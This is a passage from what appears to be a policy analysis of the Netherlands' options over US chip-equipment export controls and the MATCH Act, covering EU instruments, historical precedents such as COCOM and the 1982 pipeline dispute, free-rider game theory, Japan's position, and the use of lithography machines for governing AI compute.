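On these numbers, Europe could hurt American chipmaking more than it hurt ASML, but the United States could respond outside the chip industry. One extra percentage point of tariff on the EU's €555 billion of exports to the United States would come to €5.6 billion a year, more than all of ASML's American sales. Importers would pay part of it and trade would shrink, but Washington could raise tariffs further, while Europe has no second company like ASML to use in response.

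### Which assumptions matter most

The Dutch choice between matching and refusing can be written as a short formula. Call the lost Chinese sales L. Matching costs L plus R, the damage from any Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands for acting in its own name. Refusing costs nothing if Washington does not enforce its rules, and L plus E if it does, where E is any extra American punishment. If p is the probability of enforcement, refusing is cheaper on average when

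p < (L + R) / (L + E)

In the table, L and E come from the figures above, and the €5 billion for Chinese retaliation is invented for illustration. Amounts are in billions of euros for one year.

| Case | L | R | E | Refusing is cheaper if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US only blocks sales to China | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| US also adds one point of tariff | 6.5 | 0 | 5.6 | 54% |
| The same, but ASML resells half the machines elsewhere | 3.25 | 0 | 5.6 | 37% |
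| One point of tariff, and China would punish alignment | 6.5 | 5 | 5.6 | 95% |
| US stops all parts for a year | 6.5 | 0 | 9.9 | 40% |

If Washington did no more than the bill requires, the Dutch would have no financial reason to match the American rules in advance. They could wait to see whether officials enforced the law, then match the rules later to recover control over licences. The case for giving in early rests on the fear that Washington would punish them beyond what the bill requires.

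The two kinds of retaliation, which nobody can calculate, matter more to the choice than the lost sales that public debate concentrates on. ASML's full order book also weakens the case for resisting, because the Dutch government has less to protect if the company can sell its machines elsewhere. The tariff would fall on the whole EU, while most of the lost sales are Dutch. A country that exports cars or steel but no chip equipment would lose almost no sales from the controls and could lose a lot from the tariff, so it has reason to prefer that the Dutch comply.

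### Tariffs in Brussels, licences in The Hague

Under the EU treaties, the EU sets tariffs and negotiates trade agreements for all 27 members, while each member remains responsible for its own national security. The EU's law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, reflects this division by setting a common control list and leaving licensing to national authorities.

A country that adds its own controls under Article 9, as the Netherlands did in 2023, must notify the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists. The first compilation appeared on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023), and a new one followed in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

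Article 10 lets other EU members use such a list, but an exporter in one of those countries needs a licence only if its own authorities have informed it that the goods may serve a purpose of concern, according to Steptoe's *Revised EU dual-use regulation to enter into force*. Suppose a chip plant in Dresden had wanted to sell a used NXT:1980i to a dealer in Shanghai in early 2025. The Dutch list covered the machine but did not bind a German seller. German officials could have stopped the sale only if they had learned of it and notified the plant in time.

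The Dutch therefore had a practical reason to want other EU members to join them. A common rule would stop machines and parts from leaving through another country and make it harder for China to single out the Netherlands. Digi24 reports that the Dutch government tried to persuade other members to adopt similar controls after issuing its own order. The EU added immersion machines to its list in November 2025, which solved the problem of the Dresden plant because every member must now require a licence. The Netherlands still bears the political risk, because nearly all new machines leave from Veldhoven and a Dutch minister signs or refuses the licence.

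Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, proposes moving export control decisions to EU level. Schenk argues that The Hague now makes the decisions and faces the retaliation alone, and that sharing both would remove the point where other powers apply pressure. The arithmetic above suggests a drawback for the Dutch, since a majority of members could then trade away ASML's Chinese sales for lower tariffs on cars. The EU also has no agency like BIS to enforce such decisions. CSIS claims that the Netherlands cannot control anything outside the Wassenaar list, but the Dutch order of 2023 controlled items that were not on it.

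The division also makes a bargain with Washington awkward. Jetten can offer stricter licensing but cannot accept a lower tariff for the Netherlands alone, and Šefčovič, who can negotiate tariffs, cannot promise a Dutch licence decision. Any deal that trades licensing for tariffs needs both of them and the agreement of other EU members.

In October 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested answering Chinese limits on rare earths with tighter export controls on older chipmaking tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. The whole EU would have benefited if China had backed down, but ASML would have lost the sales and the Netherlands would have been the obvious target for Chinese retaliation.

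### Asking Trump not to enforce the law

The Dutch government has said it plans to ask the US administration not to apply the law if Congress passes the bill. TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that Sjoerdsma told reporters the administration could choose not to apply it. The Netherlands gives up almost nothing by asking and doesn't need agreement among EU members. The request also suits the White House, which has said it did not ask for the bill.

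It protects ASML only if the Commerce Department never issues the rules. If the department issued them and then ignored violations, ASML would still be breaking American law each time it shipped a machine. American authorities generally have five years to bring such a case, long enough for another president to take office. ASML's lawyers would probably advise it to comply. The House text would leave Trump less room for this than the Senate text.

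Accounts differ on how Washington received the request. Sjoerdsma said the American trade representative, Greer, felt a shared responsibility to avoid accidents, according to Omroep Brabant's *EU steunt Nederland in strijd tegen Amerikaanse 'Anti-ASML-wet'*. Digi24 reports that a person briefed on the same meeting told Politico the exchange was very confrontational. Sjoerdsma needs Greer's help, so he has reason to describe the meeting favorably. Members of the Dutch parliament also wrote to their counterparts in the US House of Representatives, and on 4 December The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly.

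### Trading alignment for concessions

The Dutch could offer some of what the Americans want, such as ending servicing at a few advanced plants. In return, they could ask to keep licensing other sales, or ask the Americans to promise not to make further demands for some years.

The Netherlands regained control over licensing older immersion machines in 2024 by adopting the American limit. In 2025, China got the United States to suspend an export rule by suspending one of its own. The Chinese precedent is more encouraging for a negotiator, because China suspended only a new restriction and kept its older ones.

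Such a deal would expose the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation. It would be easier to strike before the MATCH Act becomes law, because the act would limit what Trump could accept. The Dutch have made no public offer, probably because one would undercut their claim that existing controls are sufficient and set a minimum for the next round of talks.

### The Blocking Statute

The EU adopted the Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran, and last activated it in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Готовим меры против США* (2026) that a trade expert consulted by Reuters thought the EU might use the statute against the MATCH Act.

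The EU's blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. A company can ask the Commission for permission to obey a listed law if disobeying would seriously harm it. For the statute to cover the MATCH Act, the Commission would have to add the act to the annex, and the European Parliament or the member states could veto the addition.

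In 2018 most large European companies left Iran despite the EU's blocking statute, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one. ASML depends on the United States for parts as well as customers, and its American subsidiaries would have to follow American law anyway. If the EU applied the statute to American export controls, ASML would almost certainly ask for permission to comply with them, and without it would have to choose between EU penalties and losing its light sources. ASML already faces the threat of a similar order under China's Decree 835, so the EU and China would both be telling it to ignore the same American law.

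The statute could still help in negotiations, since it would show that Europe regards the act as illegitimate. It would not help if the Dutch government chose to match the American rules, because ASML would then be obeying Dutch law.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, covers countries that apply or threaten trade measures to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. The MATCH Act seems to qualify, since it threatens controls on machines from allied countries unless their governments change their licensing. When Schreinemacher denied in October 2023 that the Netherlands faced coercion, she was talking about an American rule that set no deadline for allies.

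The Commission investigates the suspected coercion, normally for up to four months. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population) whether coercion has taken place. If they decide it has, the Commission must first seek a settlement. If talks fail, it can respond with tariffs, limits on imports or exports, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on services and investment.

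The investigation and the vote alone take about six months, while the Senate text gives allies 150 days. The Commission could save time by opening a case now, because a threat of coercion is enough to start one. The instrument would also let Brussels restrict exports, including scanners, which it cannot do through ordinary licensing. Most importantly, it would let the EU respond in sectors where it buys a lot from the United States, such as digital services, so that it would not have to use ASML's exports as leverage.

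Using EU instruments against the United States would start a trade conflict while Washington is still deciding what tariff to put on EU goods. At a summit in Paris on 2 December, President Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure. The French trade minister has said that all EU instruments remain available but that France would not act impulsively, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The Commission has so far chosen diplomacy. A qualified majority would need the votes of countries that sell no chip equipment but would also be affected by the American response.

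### Replacing American parts

ASML could in principle reduce its dependence by buying elsewhere. The Centre for European Reform (2024) reported that the US government preferred to cooperate with European governments because it feared that European firms would switch suppliers if it imposed controls on them unilaterally.

The fear that ASML will stop using American parts is now a weaker protection. Removing them would take ASML years and mean giving up its San Diego business, and the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) could still cover its machines because of the chips inside them. Replacing the parts gradually could protect ASML from a sudden halt in deliveries, but not from American jurisdiction.

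Dependence on American technology could grow. xLight, an American company with a $150 million federal award, is developing a large laser that could supply light to as many as 16 EUV scanners at once, Amuse on X reports. If fabs adopted it, another important part of the process would be under American control.

### Wennink's criticism and the reply

Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until 2024, blames European politicians for the company's position. According to ANP's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML*, he said in a podcast that the United States recognised ASML's strategic importance before Europe did. He thinks Europe need not use ASML against anyone, but should have told Washington that the company was European and off limits, and that the two sides needed each other's technology.

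*Revamping Europe's chips strategy*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports part of this view. It recommends that the EU seek sovereignty by being indispensable to others, which means building on strengths such as ASML instead of trying to make everything itself.

Casteels replies that less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue comes from Europe, so European governments cannot offer it a market to replace the ones it might lose. The Netherlands would also find it harder to replace American parts and customers than Washington would to do without Dutch consent. In *The Limits of Leverage*, the newsletter writer guywj argues that having ASML has increased the pressure on the Dutch, and points to their reliance on American finance, cloud computing and military protection. The Dutch air force flies American F-35 fighters, and like the rest of Europe the Netherlands wants American support for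 Ukraine to continue. Such dependence had practical consequences in June 2026, when an order from Washington cut European users off from the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

ASML also weakened the Dutch government's bargaining position. In late 2023 it rushed immersion machines to China before the licences ran out, sending 21 in October and 16 in November, according to reports that Dylan cites. The Dutch government had not expected so many, and Prime Minister Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. As a result, the Dutch lost some of the American trust that their influence depended on.

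Wennink's criticism is more convincing about the past than the present. In 2019 American officials had found no legal way to stop the EUV sale, and until December 2024 the FDPR did not cover chipmaking equipment. During those years a firm Dutch refusal, with German and French support, would have forced Washington either to write new rules against its allies or to offer something in return. Washington has since written the rules, and a refusal now would depend on Europe's willingness to accept losses in other industries. The other EU trade ministers gave Sjoerdsma broad support at their meeting on 30 November, but afterwards neither he nor Šefčovič would say what the EU would do if the act became law.

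## How supplier countries could agree on controls

The European Commission wants allies to agree on controls instead of having Washington impose them, but has not said how. Western governments have coordinated export controls since 1949, and the weaknesses of their earlier arrangements still matter for chipmaking machines.

### COCOM and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, Western states limited sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. It was based in Paris, operated without a treaty and had 17 members at its largest, including the United States, the Netherlands, West Germany and Japan. Members agreed unanimously on common lists of controlled goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others, and any of them could refuse, so the United States could veto a Dutch sale and, in principle, the Netherlands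 could veto an American one.

COCOM left enforcement to each government. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard four milling machines that could move along nine axes at once and carve the complicated shape of a quiet submarine propeller. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Both companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment. An employee of a trading firm involved in the sale reported it to COCOM in December 1985, but Toshiba Machine denied the charge and the Japanese trade ministry believed the company. The case became public only in 1987.

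Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and, with exceptions, barred its parent company from American government contracts. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. The damage done by Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

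COCOM had a common list and a veto, but neither helped when a member government did not check what its own company was shipping. The punishment that hurt Toshiba came from the United States, where the company had large sales. A new EUV machine would be much harder to hide than Toshiba's shipments were, because ASML tracks every one it has installed. Spare parts and second-hand immersion machines would be easier to hide.

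### The pipeline dispute of 1982

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

The European governments refused to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign trade orders to make the turbine builder John Brown carry out its contract. In September a court in The Hague ruled that the American order did not bind Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, and that it had to deliver its seismic instruments. Washington cut several of the companies off from American goods, but Reagan withdrew the sanctions in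 November in return for little more than joint studies of East–West trade.

ChinaTalk sees three differences between the pipeline dispute and the MATCH Act. Reagan acted with little consultation, while Washington has negotiated over chip machines for years. Western Europe considered the pipeline vital to its energy supply, whereas a ban on machine sales threatens particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese have also implicitly accepted American jurisdiction by letting Washington apply its rules against smuggling through other countries.

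The last point is fair, but the second understates the Dutch position, since the government counts technological leadership among the aims of its export policy. The two cases also differ technically. The French company Alsthom could make the most critical turbine parts under an American licence, so European factories could keep going for a while without new deliveries, whereas ASML needs light sources from San Diego for every EUV machine it builds. A Dutch court could still rule today that an American order did not bind ASML, but the ruling would not get ASML the light sources.

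### What Wassenaar can and cannot do

COCOM closed in 1994, and two years later the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it, with many more members, including Russia. Wassenaar members agree on control lists but do not vote on each other's sales. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the lists of such bodies are politically but not legally binding, and each state applies them through its own laws.

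Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block additions to its control list, and Russia has done so repeatedly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that China might apply to join. All 42 members would have to consent, and a diplomat told the newspaper that there "could be different views" about an application. If China were admitted, it could veto any new control aimed at itself.

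Governments have begun to adopt the blocked items without waiting for multilateral agreement. The EU did so in its 2025 list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) calls this a break with a system in which Wassenaar was the guiding principle. The United States has rewarded countries that adopt controls equivalent to its own. A BIS rule of 6 September 2024 added quantum and chip items to the American list but lets companies ship them to those countries without a licence. TIMEWELL, a Japanese export-compliance firm, lists the rule as a framework for controls among like-minded states.

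### Two suppliers and one buyer

Even friendly governments have a reason to break an agreement. Suppose countries A and B each have a company that makes the same kind of machine, and a third country buys 50 a year from each. The profit is €20 million per machine, so each supplier country earns €1 billion a year. Each believes the added security would be worth €1.5 billion a year to it if the buyer got no machines at all.

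If only B stops, A's company raises its sales to 90 machines and earns €1.8 billion. The buyer then has 10 per cent fewer machines than before, a reduction that each supplier country values at €0.15 billion. The table shows each country's result in billions of euros a year.

| | B sells | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 1.95, B 0.15 |
| A stops | A 0.15, B 1.95 | A 1.50, B 1.50 |

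Each country does better by selling, whether or not the other does. So both sell and get €1 billion each, although they would each get €1.5 billion if both stopped. This is the free-rider problem, because each country wants the security that the other's restraint provides without giving up its own sales.

Repetition helps the agreement hold, because B can start selling again when it discovers that A has cheated. A gains an extra €0.45 billion for each year it sells secretly and loses €0.5 billion for each year after the agreement collapses. If B finds out within a year, one year of collapse wipes out A's gain. If B takes five years, about as long as the Toshiba sale stayed hidden from the public, A gains €2.25 billion, and the collapse must last four and a half years to cancel that. Quick detection therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty.

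Retaliation can also break an agreement that nobody has cheated on. Suppose both countries stop selling and the buyer punishes only B, at a cost to B of €0.8 billion a year. B is left with €0.7 billion, less than it had when both were selling, so it wants to leave. Together the two countries still have €2.2 billion, compared with €2 billion if both sell. A could keep B in the agreement by paying it €0.4 billion, which would leave each with €1.1 billion.

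The example fits deposition and etching tools best, since American, Japanese and Dutch companies can replace one another as suppliers. It fits immersion machines less well, because Nikon could take over only a small part of ASML's sales. No competitor could take over ASML's EUV sales, so the Dutch can maintain the EUV ban alone, but they bear the whole loss and most of the risk of retaliation while every ally benefits.

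COCOM's veto stopped members from openly taking over a sale that another member had given up. The export-control groups for nuclear, chemical and missile technology have a milder rule, which is that members consult before approving an export that another has recently refused. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member may make such a sale, and reports it afterwards if the goods are among the more sensitive ones.

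### Four designs

Governments have four main ways to coordinate controls on chipmaking machines. Three are in use or before Congress. The fourth, a standing group, is only an idea so far, so its row describes what members could agree on.

| | Who decides | Who bears the losses | Servicing and parts | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding | Each government, after private talks | Each country's own companies | Whatever national law covers | More talks, or American pressure |
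| Standing group of suppliers | Members together on the list, each on its licences | Members could compensate one another | One common definition | Agreed procedure, then suspension |
| EU-level list | EU for the list, national governments for licences | The exporting country | Parts, software and technology, but little of the engineers' work | EU courts, for EU members only |
| US compulsion with a deadline | Congress and the Commerce Department | American and allied companies | Licence for all servicing at listed plants | American rules apply until the ally matches them |

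**Informal understandings.** The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their January 2023 understanding quickly, and it gave China no text to attack. The drawback is that the parties can later disagree about what they promised. Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024, 20 months later, that Washington was still trying to get the Dutch and Japanese to restrict repairs of machines already in China. Either the allies had never promised this or they had promised it only in vague terms. Supporters of the MATCH Act say it resulted from the allies' failure to keep their commitments, and there is no published text to settle the matter.

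**A standing group.** CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that soon after the American rules of October 2022, allies and chip companies were calling for a new regime that would coordinate policy and let companies plan their investments. The obvious members are the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Together they hold most of the chokepoints, although Austria, Switzerland and Belgium also have important companies or institutes. South Korea's interests differ from the others' because Samsung and SK Hynix are large buyers of the equipment and run plants in China, so it would probably ask for permanent exemptions for those plants.

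Supplier countries could agree on a list of machines without much new legislation. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allies can generally control some chip equipment outside the multilateral lists, although they often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. It concluded that a lack of legal powers cannot by itself explain why allied controls differ from American ones. Controls on named Chinese plants would be harder, but the countries could share a confidential list of plants and consult it when deciding on licences.

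The group would also need negotiators who understand the machines. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut its staff's contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. Compensation would be even harder. A government can hardly pay a foreign company for lost sales, but it could share a stock of rare-earth magnets or promise a joint response if China punished one member.

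A common EU list binds 27 countries and does not depend on Russia. But it does not cover American or Japanese competitors, and EU law requires a licence for technical help only in narrow cases, mostly connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. On 30 November Šefčovič defended Europe's controls as effective and insisted that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That may be true of complete machines that need a licence, but it is harder to believe of parts, since Chinese fabs have been upgrading their scanners with components from the grey market.

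The MATCH Act would address free riding directly by applying American rules to any country still selling after 150 or 240 days, depending on the version. It also reaches further down the supply chain than most reports suggest. The House committee's text requires officials to assess components such as DUV light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is the MATCH Act?*). If American rules were extended, BIS would write to the chief executives of the allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

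Hamamoto also notes an amendment that lets officials certify an ally's compliance confidentially. An ally could then tighten its licensing without announcing it, much as in 2023. That might spare it some Chinese retaliation, but outsiders would again be unable to check the bargain. The act contains no fixed rule for sharing losses, only a duty to tell Congress about possible incentives for allies.

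Compulsion and a standing group could also work together. An ally is more likely to accept a common list if American rules would otherwise apply, and more likely to keep to the list if it helped write it. The exemption the United States gave 33 countries in December 2024 already provides the reward for joining. The arrangement still lacks a written common list, a forum for disputes and some help for a member that China singles out.

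### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a new US State Department initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, gives allies a forum for chip policy but sets no export rules. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration for the Netherlands in June 2026 and said membership would strengthen the country's trading position (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The Commission signed for the EU at about the same time (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and Germany and Greece also joined. Pax Silica has 25 participants, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in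 Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*.

The Pax Silica declaration does not oblige its members to license or refuse anything. Japan's foreign ministry published it with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The closest passage recognises the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each member keeps its own. *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policy.

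All five obvious members of a supplier group now belong to Pax Silica, so they could start there. But the group, with 25 participants, is already too large to negotiate overlay limits, and most participants make no chipmaking equipment. Membership has not protected the Netherlands either, since Congress continued with the MATCH Act after the Dutch signed.

### Japan's position in 2026

Japan would have to be part of any arrangement. It extended its 2023 list of controlled equipment in May 2025, and Hamamoto found no further change aimed at chipmaking equipment in 2026. The Japanese government has said little in public about the MATCH Act, although the act would affect Tokyo Electron's servicing as well as ASML's.

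China has put more pressure on Japan than on the Netherlands. In 2024 it threatened retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing, and Toyota was among the companies that feared for their mineral supplies. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan, including items that use rare earths, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi commented on a possible conflict over Taiwan (Ryall (2026), *China–Japan rift deepens over dual‑use goods export ban*). In September it imposed deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit silicon films. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said that export rules "targeting only Japan" went against international practice, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*.

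Japanese toolmakers are also already losing sales in China. The five largest sold 1.47 trillion yen ($9.2 billion) of equipment there in the year to March 2026, 10 to 12 per cent less than the year before. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50 per cent in the spring of 2024 to 27 per cent in early 2026. The figures come from Nikkei Asia, as reported in *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Global Times blames Japan's own controls for the decline, while Nikkei attributed it to Beijing's support for domestic suppliers.

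If Nikkei is right, Japan gives up less by agreeing to stricter controls, because part of the business is disappearing anyway. Japan also relies on American forces for its defence, especially in a conflict over Taiwan, so the Dutch probably cannot expect it to join them in openly resisting Washington. Japan has a strong interest in help against retaliation, because it is in the position of country B in the example, which the buyer punishes.

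### Why AI governance researchers care about the machines

Some researchers want governments to be able to limit AI development internationally, and they see the concentration of suppliers as useful for this. Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. In 2024 a group led by Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim listed four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are detectable, owners can deny others the use of chips, officials can measure computing power, and a few companies control the supply chain.

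Inspectors could start counting at the beginning of that chain, with the chipmaking machines. Suppose an EUV scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, which makes 900,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 25 exposures, the scanner can handle 36,000 wafers a year. With 60 large chips per wafer and a yield of 60 per cent, that gives about 1.3 million AI chips. Inspectors who knew the location of every scanner could calculate an upper limit on the number of chips in the world, then use the records of a handful of fabs to find out how many were AI chips. Under the same assumptions, a single undeclared scanner could leave the count short by about 1.3 million AI chips a year.

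A supplier group could keep count of chipmaking machines, because its members' companies install them and send the spare parts. It could also withhold servicing from a country that broke an agreement. This penalty would take effect gradually, and the group could reverse it.

Governments already measure computing power for export control. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, is rated at 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, proposed a more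 ambitious use of such measurements. Their draft agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation in a training run and verify the cap by tracking AI chips.

The count does not cover chips companies already own, except as these wear out or become obsolete. Chinese fabs make AI chips on immersion machines, so inspectors would have to watch those plants too. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given AI ability, so a fixed cap would become looser every year. The method works only while there are few suppliers, which in lithography is probably until some time in the 2030s.

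### The cost of using the machines for other bargains

Using the machines in trade disputes could ruin their value as leverage for an agreement on AI. China would have to believe that keeping to such an agreement would bring access to the machines and that breaking it would end that access. If restrictions also change with disputes over tariffs, steel or soybeans, complying with AI limits would not guarantee access. The truce of November 2025 moved in that direction, since the United States suspended an export-control rule in exchange for rare earths.

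Each restriction gives Chinese fabs another reason to buy domestic tools, which may shorten the period in which there are only a few suppliers. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also find it harder to defend controls at home as a security measure if Washington used them to help American companies or to win tariff concessions.

Supporters of strict controls argue that stopping China from making advanced chips now is worth more than a treaty that may never exist, and that a country that is behind has more reason to accept limits on everyone. But suppliers that permanently refuse to sell have little to offer in a negotiation. Nuclear suppliers faced the same choice, and since 1992 they have normally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear material. The equivalent for chips would be to sell and service scanners only for plants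 that let inspectors count their output. The MATCH Act would make that hard to arrange while it was in force, because it requires a policy of refusal, or a presumption of it, for the machines China would most want.
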